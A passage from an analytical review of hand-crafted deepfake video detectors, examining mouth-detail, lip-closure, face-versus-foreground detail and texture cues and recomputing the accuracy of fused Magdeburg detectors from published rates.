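The detector did as well on Celeb-DF as on TIMIT-DF, although Celeb-DF has much larger synthetic faces. Siegel and colleagues concluded that newer generators still leave blending flaws. The result also suggests that low resolution is not the only cause of the blur. However, the detector examines only the mouth, so it cannot distinguish blurred teeth from a video that is blurred throughout the frame. If the fakes in a collection were compressed one extra time, the detector could learn to recognize the effects of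 compression instead.

On unfamiliar videos, most of the advantage disappeared. In S3, the detector labeled 71 of the 120 real videos fake, so a "fake" label multiplied the odds that a video was fake by only 1.2. Its accuracy was better than guessing by only slightly more than the margin of error. In S7, its accuracy was eight percentage points higher than it would have been if every video had been labeled fake.

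These results are close to the AUC of 0.625 that Matern and colleagues found for teeth in unfamiliar scenes. For a detector that gives only a real-or-fake verdict, the equivalent of AUC is the average of the true positive and true negative rates, which is 0.57 in S3 and 0.67 in S7.

Siegel and colleagues thought that S7 went better because the Celeb-DF footage is more varied, so training on it produces more general rules. The detector's measure of detail, the number of keypoints divided by the number of pixels, may also contribute to the failures. If the same mouth appears at twice the width and height, and the algorithm finds the same ten corners, their density falls to a quarter. A threshold learned from one size of face could then be wrong for another.

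Clip length may also matter, as with the blink features. Features 13 to 16 record the least detailed frame with visible teeth, and a longer clip is more likely to contain a frame with little detail. Real Celeb-DF videos could therefore appear less detailed than real TIMIT-DF videos, which fits the high number of false alarms in S3. Siegel and colleagues tested neither possibility.

The detector also works only if the person opens their mouth, for example to speak. Both collections show people talking, so the tests hardly covered videos where the mouth stays closed. If a state never occurs in a video, the detector sets the features for that state to −1. A threshold test treats −1 as extremely low detail, so the program might label a real person who never shows their teeth as fake when it should give no verdict.

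### Lips that should close

The Magdeburg detector does not use the sound track. Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Phoneme-Viseme Mismatches*, compared the sound with the picture. A phoneme is a unit of speech sound, and a viseme is the mouth shape that goes with it. Most visemes vary with emphasis and volume, but almost nobody can pronounce M, B or P properly without closing the lips. The researchers therefore checked whether the lips closed whenever one of these sounds occurred.

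Google's speech recognition service transcribes the sound track, a person corrects the transcript, and an alignment program works out when each sound begins. The method takes six frames (a fifth of a second) around the start of each M, B or P, and at least one should show fully closed lips. Before the final count, the program shifts the whole sound track by up to a second in either direction to find the best match, because ordinary editing can put sound and picture slightly out of sync.

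Agarwal and colleagues judged the lips in three ways. In the manual version, an analyst compares the six frames with a reference frame in which the same person's mouth is clearly closed. The second version measures brightness along a vertical line through the middle of the mouth. Closed lips give a fairly even curve, while an open mouth adds bright peaks for the teeth and a dark dip for the space behind them. The program adds up the heights of the peaks (h) and the depths of the dips (l) in each frame i, and compares them with the reference frame r:

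difference = the smallest value of |l_i − l_r| + |h_i − h_r| among the six frames

A small difference means the mouth closed in at least one frame. The third version uses a neural network that Agarwal and colleagues trained on 15,600 labelled frames of Barack Obama.

They tested the idea on real videos, on fakes made from a new sound track, on fakes made by typing new words, and on four fakes from Instagram and YouTube. By the analyst's count, the lips closed when they should have in these shares of cases:

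| Videos | Number of videos | M, B and P sounds | Lips closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 79 | 1,582 | 99.7% |
| Fakes driven by sound | 111 | 2,323 | 76.8% |
| Fakes driven by text, longer passages | 59 | 166 | 18.7% |
| Fakes driven by text, short passages | 24 | 57 | 70.2% |
| Fakes from Instagram and YouTube | 4 | 66 | 90.9% |

The method calls a video fake if its share of errors exceeds the 0.3% found in real videos. In practice, a single error is enough unless the video is very long. With 30 seconds of video, this rule gave the following shares of correct verdicts:

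| Who or what judges the lips | Real videos | Fakes driven by sound | Fakes driven by text, short passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 96.0% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Brightness curve | 93.4% | 97.0% | 92.8% |
| Neural network | 93.4% | 97.8% | 81.0% |

The network did worst on the short text-driven fakes, which show people other than Obama. The brightness curve did not need a large training set and worked better on new faces. But the text-driven clips average only 6.5 seconds, so few can have lasted 30 seconds, and the figures presumably combine several clips. The 0.3% baseline also comes from the real videos used in the test, which may make the results look slightly better than they are.

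The four fakes from the internet show that the method weakens quickly as forgeries improve. Speech contains about seven M, B or P sounds every 10 seconds. If a fake renders 90.9% of them correctly and its errors are independent, about half of its 10-second clips and 13% of its 30-second clips will contain no errors.

Poor picture quality causes other mistakes. When Agarwal and colleagues halved the resolution of the videos and enlarged them again, the brightness curve gave the correct result for the lips in only 83.8% of cases, because blurring flattens the peaks and dips. A person could still see the small gap between the lips, so the researchers recommended manual checking when the stakes are high.

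This method and the Magdeburg mouth detector suit different fakes. A face swap normally keeps the target's expressions and can keep the original sound, so the lips should close at the right moments, just as the eyelids do. Siegel and colleagues tested the Magdeburg detector only on face swaps, so its accuracy on lip-synced videos is unknown.

Other researchers looked for signs of speech that a forger might overlook. Agarwal and Farid, in *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Aural and Oral Dynamics*, used the ears, whose shape changes slightly when the lower jaw moves. A lip-sync program may match the mouth perfectly to the new words but leave the ears moving with the original ones. *Watch Those Words* (2021) describes a method that learns how a particular person's face and head move when they say particular words. It can therefore also detect lookalikes and dubbed videos, even though no neural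 network generated the images. The method represents facial movements as Action Units, standard codes that a person can interpret.

### Recent lip-sync detectors

Most newer detectors learn which features to measure. In *Lips Don't Lie*, Haliassos, Vougioukas and colleagues (2021) describe an early example, LipForensics. They first trained a network to read lips, so that it would learn how mouths normally move, and then trained a second network to recognize fakes using what the first had learned.

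*Detecting Lip-Syncing Deepfakes* (Datta, Jia and Lyu, 2025) describes LIPINC-V2, a detector that looks for inconsistency within a video. It compares five neighbouring frames with three frames from elsewhere in the video in which the mouth is open to a similar degree. The person's teeth, tongue and lips should look alike in all of these frames if the video is real, but their shape and colour may change in a fake, even if each frame is sharp. The mouth's appearance therefore remains useful when fakes are no longer blurry, but a neural network determines which changes matter.

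LIPINC-V2 was trained on fakes from the FakeAVCeleb collection and reached an AUC of 0.97 on KoDF, a collection of Korean speakers. That test is easier than it seems, because some of the KoDF fakes come from Wav2Lip, the program that also made the training fakes. The detector did equally well on LipSyncTIMIT, for which Datta and colleagues made 9,090 fakes with five programs, using the same volunteers' recordings as TIMIT-DF. Two of the programs are versions of Wav2Lip, but the others include newer methods, one of them based on diffusion.

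LIPINC-V2's AUC on LipSyncTIMIT fell to 0.76 under heavy compression. It also detected face swaps poorly, with AUCs from 0.50 to 0.72. Like the Magdeburg detector, it needs visible lip movement.

Datta and colleagues also tried adding sound to LIPINC-V2. Using speech sounds to help choose the frames lowered the AUC on LipSyncTIMIT from 0.97 to 0.68, and giving the network measurements of the sound itself lowered it to 0.63. However, under the heavy compression that reduced LIPINC-V2 to 0.76, another detector that compares sound and picture scored 0.81, the best result in that test. Sound may help most when compression has destroyed the detail in the picture.

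*PIA* (Datta, Ranga and colleagues, 2025), which presents a second detector from the same university, tests the value of simple lip measurements more directly. The detector uses frames in which the speaker pronounces one of 14 sounds, and takes from them images of the mouth, the ratio of lip height to width, and a numerical description of the person's identity. The researchers trained and tested it on DeepSpeak v2.0, which contains 9,376 real and 7,209 fake videos of higher quality than those in FakeAVCeleb.

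The full system had an AUC of 0.992 on lip-synced fakes. The researchers then removed parts of a version that also received the names of the sounds:

| Version of PIA | AUC on lip-synced fakes |
|---|---|
| With the names of the sounds | 0.990 |
| The same, without lip height and width | 0.983 |
| The same, without pictures of the mouth | 0.684 |

Nearly all of the system's performance came from the pictures. Without them, it still had lip shape, the name of each sound and the description of identity, but it did only moderately better than guessing, even on test videos from the same collection as the training videos.

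Datta, Ranga and colleagues argue that fixed rules for matching lips to sounds are no longer enough, because newer generators make fewer errors. But they also report that in several fakes the lips did not match sounds that require closure. They do not give a rate, so their results cannot be compared with the 18.7% to 90.9% that Agarwal and colleagues found. A height-to-width ratio is also cruder than a check for complete closure, which can depend on a few pixels.

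*LoCC* (Datta, Jia and Lyu, 2026), the newest of these detectors, does not use sound. It uses a diffusion model trained on real mouths to reconstruct a video frame from the frames immediately before and after it, then subtracts the reconstruction from the actual frame. The difference should be small in a real video, because mouths move smoothly, and tends to be larger in a fake. Further networks use the frame, its reconstruction and the difference to estimate the probability that the frame is fake.

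LoCC reached an AUC of 0.98 on KoDF after training on FakeAVCeleb. On the same test, LipForensics scored 0.87, and the best competing method, which learns how audio and video fit together, scored 0.99. Both the appearance of the mouth and its timing can therefore still separate real videos from fakes, at least when a network learns the cue and the fakes come from research datasets like these.

Datta and colleagues explain that short edits are still hard to detect because changing only a word or two leaves little time for a mismatch between sound and lips to appear. They tested LoCC on finding such edits in AV-Deepfake1M, a large collection of partly altered videos. Its average precision, which measures how well it finds altered passages without false alarms, was 41% when the predicted and actual passages had to overlap by half, and 18% when they had to overlap by three quarters.

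### What a person can still check

The manual lip-closure test is the easiest of these methods to follow. An analyst can play the word "mother", show the six frames and the reference frame, and let anyone see whether the lips meet. The brightness curve is nearly as clear, since the analyst can draw it beside the picture of the mouth. Siegel and colleagues list Agarwal and colleagues' work among neural-network approaches, but neither the manual test nor the brightness curve needs a network to judge whether the lips close.

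A person can also read the Magdeburg decision trees and recount the keypoints in a frame. Judging whether a given keypoint density is abnormal is harder, because that depends on mouth size and recording quality. Matern and colleagues' cue is obvious when the teeth form a white blob, but the nine filter values that represent it mean little to a layperson.

PIA includes an easily understood measurement, lip height divided by lip width, but PIA's accuracy depends on mouth images processed by a network. LIPINC-V2 gives a probability for each second of video and LoCC gives one for each frame, so an analyst can use them to find the parts to examine. LoCC's reconstruction error can also be plotted frame by frame, but a high value shows only that the mouth differed from what the diffusion model predicted. An analyst would still have to find out whether the cause was a forgery, a sudden movement or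 a badly compressed frame.

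## The foreground: comparing detail in the face with its surroundings

The mouth detector counts details without checking whether the rest of the picture is equally blurred. The third Magdeburg detector makes that comparison by dividing the density of detail in the face by the density in the rest of the visible upper body. A low result counts as evidence of a fake.

### From passport photographs to video

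Comparing detail in the face with its surroundings is an idea from research on identity fraud. A face morph is a photograph that mixes two people's faces so that both can use the same passport. Mixing averages away fine detail in the skin, while the rest of the picture stays sharp. Siegel and colleagues applied measurements from morph detection to video because face swapping also includes a blending step. Krätzer treats the two as related problems in *Domain-Specific Forensic Process Models for Media Forensics* (2024), and reprints a 2017 paper on morphed identity photographs alongside the 2021 paper on deepfakes.

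Blending in a face swap mainly affects the edge of the mask, but stretching the small synthetic face also softens it, so the ratio of detail in the face to detail in its surroundings should still fall. *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* (2020) also relies on the blending step, but looks for discrepancies along the boundary of the pasted area.

### Three regions and eight features

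The detector marks out three regions in each frame:

- The face is the area enclosed by the landmarks on the jaw and eyebrows (0 to 26).
- The foreground is the face region extended vertically to take in the upper body.
- The surroundings are the foreground minus the face.

Siegel and colleagues describe the foreground as being at a uniform distance from the camera, which is presumably why they compare the face with the body rather than the background. A camera focused on the face should show a collar about as sharply, while a distant wall may be out of focus even in a real video.

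The detector then counts FAST keypoints, SIFT keypoints and Sobel edge pixels, three of the four kinds of detail that the mouth detector uses. For each kind, it calculates

ratio = (count in face / pixels in face) / (count in surroundings / pixels in surroundings)

In an invented example, a real face covers 20,000 pixels and contains 120 FAST keypoints, while its surroundings cover 60,000 pixels and contain 300. The densities are 0.006 and 0.005 keypoints per pixel, so the ratio is 1.2. A face swap that removes half the keypoints from the face lowers the ratio to 0.6, but poor recording quality that removes half the keypoints everywhere leaves it at 1.2. Enlarging the whole picture without changing the counts also leaves the ratio the same, because both densities fall by the same factor. The mouth detector has no such protection against changes in recording quality or picture size.

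The eight features summarize the whole video:

| Feature | What it measures | What Siegel and colleagues expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of frames without a detectable face, relative to the length of the video | Higher in fakes, because flaws in the synthetic face can defeat the face finder |
| 2 | Number of separate runs of such frames | The same |
| 3–4 | Highest and lowest ratio for FAST keypoints | Lower in fakes, and further apart |
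| 5–6 | Highest and lowest ratio for SIFT keypoints | The same |
| 7–8 | Highest and lowest ratio for Sobel edge pixels | The same |

The last three rows combine two expectations. In their text, Siegel and colleagues expect lower ratios in fakes. In their table of features, they expect the ratio to stay almost constant in a real video, so a wide gap between its highest and lowest values suggests a fake. No feature measures that gap directly, and their type of decision tree tests one feature at a time, so it can only approximate the gap with several thresholds.

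If the surroundings contain no detail of the relevant kind, the ratio is undefined and the detector uses −1 instead, as the mouth detector does for missing states. This could happen when a person wears a plain dark jumper in a dim video, and the decision tree would then treat an extremely high ratio as an extremely low one.

### Results for the foreground detector

The whole-number counts are again calculated from the published rates.

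| Pairing | Fakes called fake | Real videos called real | Accuracy | Kappa | A "fake" verdict multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (TIMIT-DF only) | 87.50% (560 of 640) | 52.33% (225 of 430) | 73.36% | 0.418 | 1.8 |
| S9 (Celeb-DF only) | 85.00% (102 of 120) | 56.67% (68 of 120) | 70.83% | 0.417 | 2.0 |
| S3 (TIMIT-DF, then Celeb-DF) | 70.00% (84 of 120) | 43.33% (52 of 120) | 56.67% | 0.133 | 1.2 |
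| S7 (Celeb-DF, then TIMIT-DF) | 79.38% (508 of 640) | 32.79% (141 of 430) | 60.83% | 0.130 | 1.2 |

The published rates for S7 imply an accuracy of 60.65%, slightly below the 60.83% that Siegel and colleagues report. Both figures are only about one point higher than the accuracy of calling every video fake.

The detector's main weakness is false alarms, so an investigator would learn little from a "fake" verdict. Even on familiar collections, it labelled 48% of the real videos in TIMIT-DF and 43% of those in Celeb-DF as fake. In S7, the share rose to 67%.

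In S3, the foreground detector classified 136 of the 240 videos correctly, as many as the mouth detector, which had been far more accurate on familiar videos. Correcting for overall blur and face size therefore gave it no advantage over the mouth detector on unfamiliar videos.

The results also cast doubt on what the detector measures. The synthetic faces in TIMIT-DF are much smaller than those in Celeb-DF, so blur from stretching should be easier to detect there. Yet the average of the true positive and true negative rates was 70% in S1 and 71% in S9. Either the ratio responds only weakly to the resolution of the synthetic face, or other differences between the collections hide the effect.

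The decision trees used the FAST and SIFT ratios but not the Sobel ratios. As expected, less detail in the face was treated as a sign of a fake. The trees also used the number of frames without a face, although what this number indicated differed between collections.

As with the other two detectors, clip length may explain some of the false alarms, because each of the six ratio features is a minimum or maximum over the clip. A minimum learned from the short TIMIT-DF clips could make real Celeb-DF videos look too soft, and a maximum learned from the longer Celeb-DF clips could do the same to real TIMIT-DF videos.

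### What else changes the ratio

In the invented example, a face swap lowered the ratio from 1.2 to 0.6. A patterned shirt can do the same in an unaltered video. If the person's clothes contain 600 keypoints instead of 300, the density in the surroundings doubles and the ratio falls to 0.6. A striped tie, a necklace or a lanyard would also lower the ratio, while a plain jumper would raise it and could hide a face swap.

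A face swap keeps the target's body, so a fake and its original show the same clothes. Any difference in the ratio between them should mainly reflect the change to the face. But an investigator rarely has the original, so the detector has to compare the video with videos of other people in other clothes. One person's real video can easily have a lower ratio than another person's fake, which probably accounts for many of the false alarms.

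The amount of detail in the face also varies. Foundation and phone beauty filters smooth the skin, much as a face swap does, while beards, wrinkles and glasses add detail. The face may be slightly blurred if the camera is focused on a microphone or a raised hand. Uneven lighting can reduce the number of keypoints found in the darker region, because FAST requires a minimum difference in brightness.

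Compression lowers both densities, but rarely by the same proportion. It tends to remove faint texture, such as pores, before it removes strong edges, such as the line between a white collar and a dark jacket. A heavily compressed real video may therefore have a lower ratio than the original recording.

Siegel and colleagues did not measure any of these effects. Their footage was easy to analyze, so the false alarm rates might be higher on ordinary phone videos.

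### Videos without a pasted face

The ratio is useful only if the face and its surroundings have different origins. In a face swap, a camera recorded the shirt and a neural network generated the face. When a model generates the whole scene, any general softness affects skin and cloth alike, and the ratio depends on how well the model renders each material. The program would still calculate its eight features and classify the video, but a result of "real" would mean only that the face was not unusually soft compared with the clothes.

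Lip-syncing is an intermediate case because it mainly alters the mouth. If a fifth of the face's keypoints are in the mouth and half of those disappear, the ratio falls by 10%. A change of shirt might lower it by far more.

*The DeepSpeak Dataset* (2026), a collection of videos of people talking as if on a video call, includes avatar deepfakes, face swaps and lip-synced videos, with each type made by several generators. An investigator would need to know how a suspected fake was made before relying on a comparison between the face and its surroundings, but often doesn't.

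### Compression errors and a neural network

Siegel and colleagues knew of no other hand-crafted detector that relied only on the image foreground. The closest method they found uses a neural network. Zhang, Zhao and Li (2020), in *A Novel Counterfeit Feature Extraction Technique for Exposing Face-Swap Images*, also look for a mismatch between the face and its surroundings, but measure traces of compression.

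The JPEG format compresses an image in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and loses some information with each save. Repeated saves usually change a block less and less. A pasted face has a different compression history from the rest of the picture, so saving the image again may change the two by different amounts. Error level analysis makes this difference visible by saving the image at a chosen quality, subtracting the new version from the old pixel by pixel, and brightening the result. An untouched photograph should give a fairly even picture, while a pasted face may stand out.

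Zhang and colleagues fed these difference pictures to a small network with two convolutional layers. They first cropped each photograph to a rectangle around the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth, plus a random margin of up to an eighth of its width and a fifth of its height on each side. The network therefore compares the centre of the face mostly with nearby skin, so a patterned shirt affects it much less than it affects the Magdeburg detector.

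Their collection contained 3,755 real face photographs and no deepfakes. To imitate a deepfake, they straightened a face, blurred it, and warped it back into place. They did this to a random half of the batch in each round of training. Their method's best accuracy was 97%, with an AUC of 0.976. Four deeper networks, with 16 to 152 layers, took ordinary pictures as input and had AUCs from 0.833 to 0.954. The least demanding of these needed about nine times as much computation as their method.

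These scores measure how well the network recognizes faces that Zhang and colleagues blurred themselves. A real deepfake has also passed through an encoder and decoder, and its maker may have sharpened it or matched its colours. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not suit losslessly saved images and works poorly on low-quality ones. Siegel and colleagues thought the method could be extended to video, but exporting a video compresses the face and its surroundings together again, which may hide the earlier differences between them.

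*Enhanced Deep Learning DeepFake Detection Integrating Handcrafted Features* tested error level analysis and four other hand-crafted measurements as additions to a network that analyzes ordinary colour images. The best combination used the discrete cosine transform, which separates coarse patterns in an image from fine ones.

### Texture and edges in 46,371 clips

*Empirical Analysis of Textural and Edge Features for Deepfake Detection* (2025) tests whether measurements of fine detail still separate real from fake when the fakes come from diffusion models. It uses DeepFake RealWorld, a collection of 46,371 clips that includes face swaps and diffusion-generated video. The best measurements included local binary patterns, which record whether each pixel is brighter or darker than its neighbours, and histograms of oriented gradients, which count edges by direction. Another measures the checkerboard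 pattern that some networks leave when they enlarge an image.

The study reports effect sizes, Δp, of about 0.25 to 0.30. *Analysis of Image Quality Characteristics and Processing Artifacts* (Jędrasiak, 2025) uses the same collection and defines Δp as the share of fakes that a measurement flags minus the share of real clips it flags. The threshold for a flag comes from real videos alone, and no classifier is involved. For example, a measurement that flagged 55% of fakes and 28% of real clips would have a Δp of 0.27.

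The results are easy to compare with the Magdeburg detector's because Δp equals the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus one. The last column below shows the accuracy each Δp value would give with equal numbers of real and fake videos.

| Measurement | Δp | Accuracy on a balanced collection |
|---|---|---|
| Best texture and edge measurements | 0.25–0.30 | 62–65% |
| Lighting and shape | 0.20–0.23 | 60–62% |
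| Sharpness | 0.17 | 58–59% |
| Magdeburg foreground detector, familiar videos | 0.40–0.42 | 70–71% |
| Magdeburg foreground detector, unfamiliar videos | 0.12–0.13 | 56–57% |

The lighting and shape figures come from *Analysis of Lighting and Shape Features in Deepfake Identification*, which uses the same clips. The sharpness figure comes from Jędrasiak, who found abnormal sharpness in 47% of fakes and 30% of real clips. Jędrasiak notes that generators can make skin and hair too sharp as well as too smooth. A detector that looks only for a soft face would miss fakes that are too sharp.

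A single texture measurement is therefore a weak cue, though better than the foreground detector on unfamiliar videos. The strength of a flag as evidence also depends on the false alarm rate, which Δp does not show. If a detector flags 30% of fakes and 5% of real clips, Δp is 0.25 and a flag multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by six. If it flags 55% of fakes and 30% of real clips, Δp is the same, but a flag multiplies the odds by only 1.8.

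It is unclear where the real videos in the collection came from. Jędrasiak's abstract lists 4,186 authentic clips, but the article later describes them as deepfakes gathered online, and its breakdown by forgery technique covers all 46,371 clips in the collection. The real clips had a median bitrate of 4.2 megabits per second, against 1.6 for the whole collection, so some of the measured difference may reflect compression. Jędrasiak found that the false alarm rate varied by at most one percentage point between real clips of different bitrates, but did not report the same check for fakes.

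Jędrasiak also applied five image-quality measurements, with unchanged thresholds, to three other public collections. The share of fakes they caught fell by four to eight percentage points, and the false-alarm rate mostly changed by no more than two. These results were much steadier than those of the Magdeburg decision trees, but the test did not include the texture measurements. The texture study reports stable accuracy above a resolution of 720p, but only 41% of the clips exceed that resolution.

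Classifiers trained on several texture measurements can score much higher. *Lightweight Deepfake Detection Based on Multi-Feature Fusion* (2025) combines local binary patterns, histograms of oriented gradients and KAZE features. It reports 92% accuracy on FaceForensics++ and 96% on Celeb-DF v2. About 91% of the videos in Celeb-DF v2 are fake, so labelling everything fake would score about 91% if the test set kept that proportion.

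## Combining the detectors: joined features, majority votes and weighted votes

Several weak measurements can work better together than alone, provided they produce errors on different videos. The three Magdeburg detectors looked suitable for this because they examine different parts of the picture. Siegel and colleagues combined them in *Media Forensics Considerations on DeepFake Detection with Hand-Crafted Features* to improve accuracy and robustness.

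### The three rules and their results

Feature-level fusion puts all 37 measurements of a video into one list and trains a single decision tree on it. Decision-level fusion keeps the three separate trees and combines only their verdicts. Siegel and colleagues tried two versions:

- The majority vote labels a video fake if at least two of the three detectors do.
- The weighted vote gives each detector a weight, adds up the weights of those that label the video fake, and calls it fake if the total exceeds 0.65.

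A vote discards how close each measurement was to its threshold, so a video whose teeth fall just short of the required detail counts the same as one whose teeth are a white smear. A decision tree trained on the joined features can test eyelid speed when the tooth measurement is borderline. But with 37 features to choose from and sometimes only 110 training videos, the tree can easily pick a threshold that works only on those videos.

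The table gives the results for the four main pairings, with whole-number counts calculated from the published rates.

| Pairing | Rule | Fakes called fake | Real videos called real | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (TIMIT-DF only) | Joined features | 98.13% (628 of 640) | 96.74% (416 of 430) | 97.57% | 0.949 |
| | Majority vote | 98.75% (632) | 79.53% (342) | 91.03% | 0.808 |
| | Weighted vote | 97.03% (621) | 91.40% (393) | 94.77% | 0.890 |
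| S9 (Celeb-DF only) | Joined features | 95.83% (115 of 120) | 92.50% (111 of 120) | 94.17% | 0.883 |
| | Majority vote | 94.17% (113) | 78.33% (94) | 86.25% | 0.725 |
| | Weighted vote | 94.17% (doubtful, see below) | 91.67% (110) | 90.42% | 0.808 |
| S3 (TIMIT-DF, then Celeb-DF) | Joined features | 38.33% (46 of 120) | 70.83% (85 of 120) | 54.58% | 0.092 |
| | Majority vote | 64.17% (77) | 53.33% (64) | 58.75% | 0.175 |
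| | Weighted vote | 55.83% (67) | 59.17% (71) | 57.50% | 0.150 |
| S7 (Celeb-DF, then TIMIT-DF) | Joined features | 64.22% (411 of 640) | 63.02% (271 of 430) | 63.74% | 0.265 |
| | Majority vote | 91.41% (585) | 26.74% (115) | 65.42% | 0.202 |
| | Weighted vote | 70.94% (454) | 63.72% (274) | 68.04% | 0.343 |

### Does combining beat the mouth detector?

After giving the S1 and S9 results for joined features, Siegel and colleagues write that this "outperforms the best individual detector". That is clearly true on S1, where the mouth detector alone made 62 mistakes on the 1,070 videos of TIMIT-DF and the joined tree made 26. On S9, however, the mouth detector classified 227 of the 240 videos correctly, the joined tree 226, and both votes fewer. The one-video difference is not statistically meaningful, but it does not show an improvement over the mouth detector. A year later, Kraetzer and colleagues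 nevertheless cited the 2021 experiments as having shown that fusion increases performance over single detectors.

As a broader test, the table compares each rule's accuracy on all nine pairings with that of the best single detector, which is the mouth detector except where noted.

| Trained on | Tested on | Best single detector | Joined features | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
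| TIMIT-DF | TIMIT-DF | 94.21% | 97.57% | 91.03% | 94.77% |
| TIMIT-DF | DFD | 76.36% | 66.36% | 69.09% | 70.91% |
| TIMIT-DF | Celeb-DF | 56.67% (tied with foreground) | 54.58% | 58.75% | 57.50% |
| DFD | TIMIT-DF | 64.95% | 65.05% | 59.72% | 67.00% |
| DFD | DFD | 96.36% | 97.27% | 61.18% | 95.45% |
| DFD | Celeb-DF | 54.02% (foreground) | 56.25% | 52.08% | 53.75% |
| Celeb-DF | TIMIT-DF | 67.85% | 63.74% | 65.42% | 68.04% |
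| Celeb-DF | DFD | 69.09% | 60.00% | 62.73% | 65.45% |
| Celeb-DF | Celeb-DF | 94.58% | 94.17% | 86.25% | 90.42% |

Fusion beats the best single detector in nine of the 27 comparisons. (The count drops to eight if the blink detector's accuracy on S3 was 57.50%, as in the summary table, rather than 54.17%, as in the text.) Apart from joined features on S1, no gain exceeds 2.3 percentage points, while several losses are much larger. The mouth detector alone averages 74.9% accuracy over the nine pairings, compared with 73.7% for the weighted vote, 72.8% for joined features and 67.4% for the majority vote.

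The table's 61.18% accuracy for the majority vote when trained and tested on DFD must be wrong, or must come from different trees than the individual detectors' results. In those results, the mouth detector misclassified four of the 110 videos and the foreground detector 29. The vote fails only when at least two of the three detectors fail, and any two include the mouth or foreground detector. It could therefore fail on at most 33 videos, so its accuracy should have been at least 70%.

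Siegel and colleagues concede that fusion did not improve detection on unfamiliar videos. They attribute this to thresholds that differed between the training collections. Joining the features does not correct this difference, and in S3 it reversed the bias. The three separate detectors had flagged too many real videos as fake, whereas the tree using the joined features missed 74 of the 120 fakes.

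### Why the majority vote does badly

The majority vote's results on S9 follow almost entirely from those of the single detectors. Let m, b and f be the probabilities that the mouth, blink and foreground detectors classify a video correctly. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are right is

P = mb + m(1 − b)f + (1 − m)bf

For fakes, the three rates are 0.975, 0.750 and 0.850, so P = 0.731 + 0.207 + 0.016, or about 95%, compared with a published rate of 94.17%. For real videos, they are 0.917, 0.633 and 0.567, so P = 0.581 + 0.190 + 0.030, or about 80%, compared with a published 78.33%. The same calculation for S1 gives 98.4% for fakes and 80.5% for real videos, compared with published rates of 98.75% and 79.53%.

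The majority vote loses accuracy when the two weak detectors outvote the strong one. On S9, it flagged 26 real videos as fake, while the mouth detector alone flagged only ten. So in at least 16 cases, the blink and foreground detectors outvoted a correct result from the mouth detector. The mouth detector missed only three fakes, so the other two could do little to offset these errors.

On S9, a "fake" result from the blink or foreground detector roughly doubles the odds that a video is fake, while a "real" result from the mouth detector divides them by about 37. If the mouth detector labels a video real and the other two label it fake, multiplying these factors gives odds of nine to one that the video is real, but the majority vote labels it fake.

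In the reverse case, the mouth detector labels the video fake and the other two label it real. The odds are then only about 1.2 to 1 in favour of fake. With equal numbers of real and fake videos and independent errors, the best rule for S9 would be to always follow the mouth detector.

On S7, the blink detector labelled 1,041 of the 1,070 videos fake, so nearly every video had one of the two votes needed for a fake label. The majority vote therefore usually labelled a video real only if the mouth and foreground detectors both did, which explains why it correctly labelled just 115 of the 430 real videos.

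Voting works better when the voters are about equally good. If three people each judge 70% of pictures correctly and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time, and with seven people this rises to 87%. *Crowd–powered Face Manipulation Detection* (2022) reports an experiment that combined the decisions of 223 participants to simulate groups of up to seven examiners judging morphed, swapped and retouched faces. Single examiners did only moderately well, but the groups were highly accurate, especially when more confident answers counted for more. Those weights could change from picture to picture, unlike the weights of the Magdeburg detectors, which are the same for every video.

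### What the weighted vote amounts to

Siegel and colleagues calculated three sets of weights, one for each training collection. The weights are the detectors' accuracies, scaled to add up to one. For Celeb-DF, the accuracies on S9 add up to 234.58 (69.17 + 94.58 + 70.83), so the mouth detector's weight is 94.58/234.58 = 0.403.

| Weights from | Blink | Mouth | Foreground | Blink and foreground together | Mouth with the lighter of the other two |
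|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT-DF | 0.329 | 0.377 | 0.294 | 0.623 | 0.671 |
| DFD | 0.258 | 0.421 | 0.321 | 0.579 | 0.679 |
| Celeb-DF | 0.295 | 0.403 | 0.302 | 0.597 | 0.698 |

The group set the threshold by hand at 0.65. At that threshold, all three sets of weights produce the same result, which is that a video is labelled fake if the mouth detector and at least one other detector label it fake. This is because the blink and foreground weights add up to less than 0.65, and the mouth weight alone is also below 0.65.

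The rule can only remove "fake" verdicts that the mouth detector has given. It cannot add any. It therefore cannot lower the mouth detector's true negative rate, and it cannot raise its true positive rate. Compared with the mouth detector alone, it made these changes:

| Pairing | False alarms removed | Fakes lost | Net change in correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 11 | 5 | +6 |
| S3 | 22 | 20 | +2 |
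| S7 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| S9 | 0 | 10 (or 4) | −10 (or −4) |

S9 is in doubt because its published rates do not match its published accuracy. Rates of 94.17% for fakes and 91.67% for real videos would give an accuracy of 92.9%, but Siegel and colleagues report 90.42%, and their kappa is consistent with the lower figure. If the accuracy is right, the error is probably in the true positive rate, which should read about 89.2%, or 107 of the 120 fakes. The true negative rate cannot be the wrong one, because it would have to drop to 86.67%, below that of the mouth detector.

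That is an inference, and there is evidence against it. The majority vote can catch a fake that the weighted vote misses only if the mouth detector also missed it, and the mouth detector missed three. So if the weighted vote caught 107 fakes, the majority vote caught at most 110, but its published rate corresponds to 113. The rates may therefore be right, and the accuracy and kappa wrong. The weighted vote would then have classified 223 of the 240 videos correctly instead of 217. Both numbers are below the mouth detector's 227.

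Weighting by accuracy also understates the differences between the detectors. A detector that guesses at random is right half the time on a balanced collection, so it would get half the weight of a perfect one. If the group had scaled the kappa values from S9 instead, the mouth detector would have had a weight of 0.53, more than the other two combined.

The weighted total is more useful as a score than as a verdict, because it separates a video that all three detectors flagged from one that only the mouth detector flagged. On S9 the total has an AUC of 0.955, against 0.946 for the mouth detector alone (the average of its two rates). The total also does slightly better when the detectors are trained on Celeb-DF and tested on TIMIT-DF (0.698 against 0.671) or DFD (0.712 against 0.691). Its highest value is 0.960, on DFD alone, but the mouth detector scores 0.964 there. The small gains elsewhere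 suggest that the weaker detectors carry some information that a yes-or-no rule discards.

### When mistakes coincide

The calculation that worked for the majority vote on S1 and S9 fails on S3. If the detectors' errors were independent, the vote would have caught about 82% of fakes and cleared 34% of real videos. It actually caught 64% of fakes, fewer than any single detector did, and cleared 53% of real videos, more than any single detector did.

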